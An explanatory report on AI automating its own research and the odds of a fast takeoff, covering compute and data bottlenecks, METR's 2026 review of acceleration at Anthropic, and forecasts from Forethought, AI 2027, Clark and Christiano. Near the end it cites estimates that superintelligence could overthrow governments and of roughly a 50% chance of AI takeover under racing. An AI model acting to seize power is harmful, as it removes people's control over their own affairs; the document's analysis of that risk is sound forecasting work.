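Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, doubts that money can work so quickly. Much of what makes a good AI researcher, such as running a computing cluster the size of a small city or coordinating dozens of projects, exists only as experience in people's heads. Even if every employee of the chip-maker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he argues, a company would need months of recordings before training could start, the first attempt would fail, and engineers would then have to work out how to use this new kind of data. Reed expects such delays to lengthen a takeoff by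 several years. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) also argues that automating AI research isn't enough to produce superintelligence in every field.

Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds practice environments (simulated tasks with automatic scoring) for several leading developers. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text that the model reads. Only experts in such attacks can design good tasks, and McIntyre says there are few of them to hire. He warns that anyone who tries to go faster will "just produce slop". Because he sells these environments, he has some interest in their being hard to make, but developers who built their own would face the same shortage of experts.

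Better data may account for much of the progress that researchers credit to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge's view that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". They distinguish filtering web text, which looks like a one-time gain, from designing practice environments, which AI systems might take over. They also cite the opposing view that most new algorithms get more out of the same data. The data objection is much stronger for jobs like running a chip factory than for the software loop, where most of the work happens on computers and leaves a record.

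### Research taste

Someone also has to decide which experiments are worth running, a skill researchers call taste. If AI systems lack it, people must still choose the projects, and research can speed up only as far as they can keep up.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) cites OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks, grouped by how long a person would need. On tasks of under 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. The task length at which they would succeed 80% of the time was roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the period as a whole. On METR's benchmark of coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached about three hours at the same success rate, though Naam concedes that the tasks differ. He also cites Anthropic's chart of its internal research, in which AI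 worked on or led more than 90% of tasks but completed none of them by itself.

These figures measure reliability as much as taste. Anthropic tested taste more directly by comparing its models' research decisions with those of its staff. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. These results make it hard to argue that AI can't develop good research judgement, though they cover single decisions and don't show that a model could steer a project for months.

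Better research judgement also reduces the computing power needed. A researcher with poor judgement can make up for it by trying everything, but that takes a great many chips, while one with excellent judgement needs few experiments and is less affected by a shortage of chips. If AI systems came to choose experiments much better than the best people do, a lack of computing power would therefore hold them back less. If their judgement remained mediocre, both limits would slow progress.

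### Do ideas run out faster than AI improves?

Progress in most fields takes more research as the easy discoveries run out. Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found something similar in AI, according to Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog. AI progress had accelerated, but each unit of progress cost more research money than the one before. They concluded from an economic model of self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

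The fact that new ideas are getting harder to find doesn't by itself show that a fast takeoff would stop, because estimates of r, including Forethought's, already account for it. The rising cost of progress that Garicano and Imas measured also partly reflects the choice to train bigger models, since their spending figures include the cost of ever larger computing clusters.

Naam estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues, which multiplies three numbers. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself.

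1. The returns to research. Software efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so the ratio of their growth rates is 1.
2. How much capability better software brings. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 has added roughly 6.5 points.
3. How much each extra point raises research effort. This is the hardest to measure, and direct evidence hardly exists.

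Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, the loop sustains itself if each point makes researchers at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, a little over half of the 15% required. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain.

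Naam's gap is much wider. If the first two numbers are right and the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, those 16 points multiplied research effort by only about 1.3 to 1.6. His follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, cites OpenAI data that would fit the top of that range. Per researcher, the company used 124 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models process) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. The number of experiments could understate the gain, though, if AI also made each experiment better.

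The 15% threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold for all software improvements together. With that figure, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the engineers' 9% would exceed it. The threshold could also be higher than 15%, because research effort may have grown much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

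An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the effect of each point is rising, and their model doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Naam's calculation is good evidence that the loop was not accelerating by itself in mid-2026, but weak evidence about what happens when AI systems take over the remaining work. A sudden rise in research labour could produce a fast takeoff even if the loop never sustained itself.

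### Losses at each step

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made a broader case in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* in March 2026. He accepts that AI systems are improving themselves, but argues that a runaway loop requires them to do so without people, gain more in each round than in the last, and lose nothing to friction. He expects losses at every step to keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

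One source of friction is that AI systems can optimise only narrow targets. An agent can improve a single test score overnight, but a model with a better score isn't always more useful, and the best researchers make many improvements work together. Lambert recalls the excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, about AutoML, software that searched for better model designs, but it never changed his job. Money and company politics also cause friction, since somebody has to decide who gets the chips. He doubts that a company would let AI systems use billions of dollars of compute as they like.

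Lambert's main argument is that adding more agents brings diminishing returns. A researcher can usefully direct three or four, and some people can manage thirty, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to have the same problem. Copies of one model also tend to propose the same solutions. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a tenth of a job cannot be shared out, ten thousand workers cannot finish it more than ten times as fast as one.

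The law also implies that a sixfold speed-up is impossible only if more than a sixth of research work stays at its old pace. If researchers spend a twentieth of their time choosing projects, and that is the only work AI cannot do, research could still go up to twenty times as fast.

Naam used experiments with groups of agents to gauge the loss. He found that the clearest evidence on larger groups points to gains that are logarithmic or weaker, so each tenfold increase in agents adds no more improvement than the one before. By his reading, Chan and colleagues assumed that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That corresponds to an exponent λ of about 1.4 in Jones's equation, where λ is at most 1.

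The outcome depends on λ. If λ is 0.3, a sixfold speed-up takes about 400 times as much research labour, which a leading developer might well have after full automation. If λ is 0.1, it takes about 60 million times as much, which no developer could run. Naam acknowledges that the data are thin. The experiments he collected tested how well groups of agents solve hard problems, whereas research also includes many separate jobs that agents can do side by side, such as testing a hundred unrelated ideas. They would still need the chips to run the tests.

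### The comparison with mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the sceptics are about to be surprised, as sceptics about AI in mathematics were. Noahpinion quotes him recalling that models in 2023 couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI systems have overtaken the best people within a few years in every field where a program can check answers and the systems can practise thousands of times. He thinks AI research is such a field, and that much of it rewards persistence and connecting ideas from different areas. An automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

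Patel's analogy is a strong reply to anyone who thinks slow progress in 2026 predicts slow progress in 2028. Its weak point is that checking results takes more computing power in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof with very little computing power, whereas testing a training method means training a model. A mathematician who works 50 times as fast produces 50 times as many proofs to check, but an AI researcher who speeds up as much may spend most of the week waiting for chips. The analogy is therefore a better reply to the objections about data and taste than to the one about compute.

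AI systems that become skilled at tasks programs can check may also fail to become skilled at other work. Robin Hanson, in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, leans towards the view that general intelligence is mostly a large stock of particular skills rather than a few powerful ways of learning. If so, developers must train AI systems separately for each kind of work, and superhuman skill at mathematics would add little skill elsewhere. Patel himself, in the Transformer article, expects AI systems to need enormous amounts of expert demonstration in every field they are to master.

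The software loop could still accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that affect the economy, and only the narrow ones feed back into the loop. AI research might therefore speed up enormously while most jobs changed little. Even such a narrow takeoff could be dangerous. Hanson grants that one AI far better than the others at military and security coding could upset the balance of power, though he worries much less if many companies sell similar systems.

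### Which limits would prevent, delay or cap a fast takeoff?

Cunningham and Whitfill, two of the economists behind the three-number model, reviewed the possible bottlenecks in a note for METR (2026). They found no overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Compute would prevent a fast takeoff if the frontier-experiments estimate is right. Extra AI researchers would then achieve almost nothing without extra chips, and progress would stay tied to the world's stock of AI chips, which grows about 3.3-fold a year. Local opposition could slow that growth. In the United States, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The need for human judgement would prevent a fast takeoff if people had to keep doing more than about a sixth of the work at their present speed. A λ as low as 0.1 would also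 prevent a fast takeoff.

Training time, missing data and company politics are more likely to cause delays, and the effect of a delay depends on when it comes. If a developer spends two years recording its experts before AI systems can do the whole job, the takeoff starts two years later and can be just as fast. If every round of improvement needs months of new recordings, as Reed expects, the takeoff itself lasts for years.

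Diminishing returns mostly limit how far a spurt in progress goes. With r below 1, progress can leap when AI takes over the research and then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues describe two other ways a spurt can end. AI may improve only some of the algorithms used to train a model. If two steps each account for half the cost, making one free only halves the total. An algorithm may also be close to its natural limit. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast, however good the AI programmers become.

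## Has AI already begun to speed up its own development?

AI very probably sped up work at one or more leading developers in 2026, including Anthropic, where it may have roughly doubled the pace. People still chose and ran the research. The best evidence comes from an outside investigation, but Anthropic kept its most informative findings out of the published version.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

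Staff of the evaluator METR studied internal records at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a gradable result, such as a coding problem with tests. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a true speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

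The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcounts and spending on AI agents, and held about fifteen interviews with staff. They did not try the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, according to a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

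METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. A larger problem is that Anthropic could remove anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central question.

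### The capability index

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR dated each model by when most employees could use it, so the analysis includes models that were never released to the public.

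The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Markus Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the error in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most versions fitted the data about equally well.

Studying one company does avoid a problem with industry-wide figures, where total growth can speed up even when each company grows at a steady rate. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had kept growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it.

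But a single company's progress can speed up because it is catching up with its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make its later pace look more impressive. Or its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case the comparison is unfair to Anthropic.

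Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that Ord reached 1.4 by a different method. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a single jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord found that the later slope was only 1.4 times the old one. The later unreleased models count somewhat against his reading, because scores kept climbing after Mythos. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied to Ord that the index was never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic let it publish. He may be right, but outsiders can't check this.

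The index also favours tasks that are easy to grade, and real research is often hard to grade. This could make the measured acceleration too high or too low. METR noticed that the rise in mathematics scores had barely sped up during a year in which AI solved famous open problems. One possible reason is saturation, where models already get nearly every question right and scores have little room to rise. METR says Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Its own tests of public models have a similar problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published later in November, reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure.

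### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On that guess, if Anthropic's pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times its old level. Using Ord's figure of 1.4 instead of a doubling, AI would have raised it to about 1.3 times.

The guess is based partly on ruling out other causes. METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but they explain less well why it lasted. The timing also fits, because Claude became able to write code unaided for hours around October 2025. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with Claude they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest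 factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

A doubling of the pace is not by itself a sign that AI is doing research, because the pace also nearly doubled from early 2024, when AI agents could do very little research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the capabilities index grew about 90% faster from April 2024 than in the two years before. That speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and with developers' heavier use of reinforcement learning. People had found a productive new way to train models, and the same thing could have happened again in late 2025. METR had internal data on algorithmic progress that it could use to tell these explanations apart, but Anthropic redacted much of it.

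AI was still acting as an assistant. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" in several of them. Rodriguez reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish in early 2026 and about a quarter of it by August, with people supervising. Such an assistant could still double the pace of development, since building an experiment in an afternoon saves a scientist a great deal of time even if the AI can't tell whether the idea was any good.

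### Did METR find anything that would slow it down?

METR looked for limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments and data. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. The public version leaves out most of the analysis.

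The acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence against the strictest kind of compute bottleneck, in which extra research labour achieves nothing without additional large experiments. Whitfill and Wu's less favourable estimate implied such a bottleneck, and under it AI assistance could hardly have sped Anthropic up. The evidence would be better if the public knew whether Anthropic's compute for experiments had also grown faster than before, because METR's firm statement concerned only training compute.

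A limit that nobody notices at twice the old pace could still constrain progress at six times the old pace. For example, a laboratory that used to leave a tenth of its chips idle can run more experiments for a while before running short. So METR's twelve-month finding is much more relevant to the start of a takeoff than to how far one could go.

### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to METR on the day of publication. His full statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers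 how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

The argument about a road map is a reasonable one for withholding details of training methods, but it is less persuasive for withholding an overall figure. Anthropic's figures had already caused confusion. Its safety policy has a threshold at which AI speeds up progress enough to fit two years' worth into one. In August its public risk report put the speed-up below a factor of two. In the private version, Brinsa writes, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

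METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

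Anthropic then changed its position within days. In its 2 November filing to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that it might be approaching the threshold. In the 10 November version, it treated the threshold as reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news report. Anthropic based this on the current pace and on what it expected of its next models. The filing is a notable admission, though Anthropic has a financial interest in looking careful and also an interest in looking far ahead of its competitors.

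### Why staff estimates and lines of code mislead

The largest claims about AI's effect on research come from the researchers themselves. In October, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive in their own work. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figures came from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

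People asked about productivity may have different quantities in mind. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers had reported earlier. By its definition, Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff lost all AI assistance but worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, not just coding. Its author considered a gain of that size very unlikely. An engineer may honestly count a chart that now takes ten minutes instead of a day as a day saved, even though she might not have thought it worth making without AI.

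METR tested this kind of self-assessment in an experiment published in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose for each task whether they could use AI. They expected AI to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it.

The result is out of date as a measure of how much AI helps, because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, the original participants who returned were about 18% faster with AI. But the experiment had become less reliable, because many programmers didn't want to work without AI, and some withheld the tasks for which they most wanted it. The new figure therefore probably understates the benefit. The original result still shows that people can badly misjudge their own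 speed, even right after they finish the work.

Poor surveys can also make AI look less capable than it is. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its models posed very little risk from automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and objected that the survey's sample was too small, its questions too coarse and their framing unhelpful. It also objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but on the basis of other evidence.

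Counting code doesn't rely on memory, but it has other faults. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, mostly by directing and reviewing Claude's work instead of typing. Anthropic added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A model can write a long program where a short one would do, and engineers can use it for marginal projects that would otherwise take too much effort.

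Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, nevertheless argued that an eightfold rise in code makes a gain of more than twofold for Anthropic's researchers plausible, because 8 is close to e², so its natural logarithm is about 2. The logarithm is relevant if each additional line of code is worth less than the one before. Suppose an extra line is worth half as much when engineers write twice as much code, and a quarter as much when they write four times as much. Eight times the code is then worth about three times the original amount (1 + ln 8 ≈ 3.1). If code made up half the value of a researcher's work and the other half stayed the same, the researcher would be about twice as productive.

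The illustration depends heavily on how fast the value of an extra line drops. If an extra line is worth only a quarter as much once output has doubled, and a sixteenth as much once it has quadrupled, the same researcher gains about 44%. We can't tell from lines of code which rate is closer to the truth, but they make it hard to believe that AI had no effect.

### From a doubled pace to a fast takeoff

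Two years of AI progress in one falls short of a fast takeoff, which requires three. If METR is right that training compute grew no faster than before, the whole acceleration must have come from better software. Based on the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, software progress would have to be about 3.4 times as fast as usual to double the overall pace, and almost six times as fast to triple it. Going from double to triple would therefore require software progress to speed up by a further 70% or so, a smaller proportional increase than the 3.4-fold one Anthropic may already have achieved.

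An earlier baseline could narrow the gap to the threshold further. METR compared 2026 with a period that began in March 2024, and Epoch found that progress on its index was about half as fast before then. Multiplying METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 by Epoch's 1.9 gives about 2.7 years of progress at the pace of 2022 to 2024, which is close to the threshold. This calculation assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at every level, which nobody has shown. Part of the total also came from the switch to reasoning models, which was not a result of AI doing research.

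On METR's baseline, AI progress at a constant doubled pace would never become a fast takeoff, because that requires AI's contribution to keep growing.

Anthropic's record shows at most one doubling of the pace of development, which is consistent with a feedback loop that is about to die out or one that is about to take off. METR said its estimate might be too low, partly because there were signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, and several researchers brought their forecasts forward after reading the report. A second doubling that took less time than the first would be evidence for a takeoff.

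The generation time is another clue. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, in August or September, and in September or October. That is one every month or two, whereas Forethought had assumed that a training run takes three months. But runs can overlap, and a model that finishes training in September may have had no part in designing the one that finishes in October. Anthropic could clear this up by publishing how long each model took to train and which earlier models helped build it, without disclosing any of its methods.

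## How likely do researchers and forecasters think a fast takeoff is?

In the podcast debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, put it at more than 50%. Both meant an explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

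Most other published figures are hard to compare with these because they are estimates of different things, such as when AI will take over AI research, how fast progress would then go, or how likely a catastrophe is.

### The Forethought simulation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives the most direct estimate. It puts the chance of a fast takeoff, meaning at least three years of AI progress within one year, at about 60%, and the chance of at least ten years of progress within one year at about 20%. For the same gains within four months, the chances are about 40% and 10%. All four figures assume that AI has already automated AI research, and the paper does not estimate when that would happen.

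The simulation starts when a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. This raises research labour 900-fold, while the stock of chips stays fixed. The outcome depends mainly on three inputs.

The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves when these systems first start work than it did from 2020 to 2024. Forethought used a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, based partly on a survey of five AI researchers. The researchers' direct estimates of the speed-up averaged tenfold, but their estimates of its separate sources, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, implied a 28-fold speed-up.

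Progress then accelerates if the returns to research, r, are above 1. Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, which gives about a 60% chance that it is above 1.

Forethought guessed that software efficiency has room to improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before it reaches a limit, equal to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. It reached this range by estimating that training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, then adding guesses about how far AI might go beyond that. As software nears the limit, r falls to zero and progress stops.

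The simulation then drew random values from these ranges many times and counted how often each outcome occurred. The one-year results depend heavily on the initial speed-up. Forethought assumed that software had produced half of past progress, so a fast takeoff from software alone requires software to improve six times as fast as usual over the year, and ten years of progress in one requires twenty times. If the initial speed-up is equally likely to fall in each doubling between 2 and 32, 60% of the runs start above six and 17% start above twenty. The simulation's unrounded results were 57% and 18%, so the feedback loop barely changed these shares, presumably because the runs that sped up offset the runs that slowed down.

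The feedback loop matters more over shorter periods. Three years of progress in four months requires an eighteenfold pace. Only 21% of the draws start above that pace, but about 40% of the runs fit three years of progress into four months. Someone who accepts Forethought's view of r but thinks that 900 times the labour would speed up software progress only threefold should therefore put the probability of a fast takeoff well below 60%.

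Forethought said it had little faith in its model's specific numbers, warning of "garbage in, garbage out". It was more confident that progress could easily be three times as fast as usual over a year and might be ten times as fast, but would not be thirty times as fast without a fundamentally new kind of AI. The model holds the number of chips fixed, which makes its estimates too low if companies keep buying more, and it assumes that nobody pauses to check safety or legal risk, which makes them too high. It also assumes that labour can partly make up for scarce computing power (an elasticity of substitution of 1), but whether it can is one of the least settled questions in the field. Erdil and Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, which is far less than a fast takeoff requires.

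### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, describes an intelligence explosion in 2027. In the accompanying *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that superintelligence would arrive about a year after a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of the best programmers faster and cheaply. They assumed that the coder would arrive in March 2027 and that training compute would not grow.

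They guessed how long human researchers would need for each step towards superintelligence, and how much AI would speed up the work. They estimated that people would need about 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best human researcher to one that is vastly better. With AI making software progress 25 times as fast at the start of this step and 250 times as fast at the end, it would take about four months. The guesses were extremely uncertain. For the last step, to superintelligence, the estimated time human researchers would need ranged from 2.4 years to a million years, and the resulting date for superintelligence ranged from June 2027 to after 2100.

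The AI 2027 scenario was faster than its authors expected. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a writer who worked on the scenario, gives Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and suggests treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. That implies about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least as fast.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model and moved its median date for fully automated coding three to five years later. *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes this mostly to better modelling, not to new evidence. The old model implicitly assumed that software never gets harder to improve, and it gave partly automated research too much credit, in part because of a bug. Fixing these two problems added about two years.

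The AI Futures Project's new model also made a fast takeoff less likely. Forethought had counted every improvement as additional AI workers, whereas the AI Futures Project expected an explosion to come mainly from better research taste. In its median case, improving taste alone could not sustain an explosion, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research took 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings got faster. Eli Lifland, the model's co-author, put the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence at 30% within a year and 60% within three years, compared with the model's 26% and 43%. His estimates were higher partly because the model left out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy.

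The group's dates moved earlier again in April 2026, partly because METR's time horizon was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and the dates moved only slightly earlier.

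*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) was published on 10 November, five days after METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. All of the group's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they meant AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

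METR's report was the biggest reason. The group calculated from it that AI had progressed 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model run had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods of dating the superhuman researcher:

- Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027.
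- Extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic had automated gave late 2027.
- Extending the trend in staff's own estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of their earlier model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up gave February 2027.

These results are less independent than they look, because the methods rely heavily on METR's findings and on what Anthropic's staff reported. The February date also comes from a model that had given the speed-up a very low probability, and the group had not worked out why the model was wrong. If METR's estimate is too high, which METR thought possible, several of the dates are too early. The blogger thezvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

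### Clark and Christiano

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in May 2026 that there was at least a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028, though he didn't expect it in 2026. His argument in *Automating AI Research* is mostly about engineering. He pointed to AI that could reproduce the results of published papers, and to Claude models, which in under a year went from speeding up a small training program 2.9-fold to speeding it up 52-fold. Clark thought AI could not yet invent radically new ideas but might not need to, because most progress comes from scaling up a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

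Some of Clark's evidence was less favourable. When AI agents had to fine-tune small models to do better on benchmarks, the best agents scored 25% to 28%, while human researchers scored 51%. Clark gave no probability for how fast progress would be after 2028.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and later headed safety at the US government's AI institute, also wrote a well-known argument for a slow takeoff, so his warnings in November 2026 attracted particular attention. He sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). On the same podcast, he spoke more loosely of "a reasonable chance" (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

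Christiano made the same case in that month's Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He compared AI research with mathematics, where he thought AI had produced more advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI research is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power, but also attracts far more investment. He saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years.

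Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, summarises another of his estimates, that there would be roughly a 50% chance of an AI takeover if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. This is an estimate of the danger of racing ahead, not a forecast of takeoff speed.

### Interviews with researchers

These forecasters have all thought about takeoff for years. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed a wider group of 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees agreed that AI could come to improve itself, but disagreed about when and how quickly, and the academics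 were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

Company researchers may be better informed, since they use unreleased models and see how much of the work AI already does. They may also have joined these companies because they expected rapid progress, and many of them own shares. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations. The academic group was also small and mostly junior, with three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five doctoral students.

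Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part, so the participants were probably more likely than others to find the subject important. Ten of them came through personal contacts or recommendations from other interviewees. The figure of 20 out of 25 therefore isn't a reliable estimate of opinion across the field. It also measures worry rather than probability, since a person can be very worried about an event they consider unlikely.

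### Combining the estimates

The chance of a fast takeoff is the chance that AI automates its own research multiplied by the chance that a fast takeoff follows. Clark gives at least a 60% chance of automation by the end of 2028. Forethought gives about a 60% chance that automation would lead to three years of progress in one, and a 20% chance that it would lead to ten. Multiplying these gives 36% for three years of progress in one and 12% for ten.

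| Who | Event | Condition | Probability | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | At least 3 years of progress within 1 year | AI research fully automated, fixed compute, no human delays | about 60% | August 2025 |
| Forethought | At least 10 years of progress within 1 year | Same | about 20% | August 2025 |
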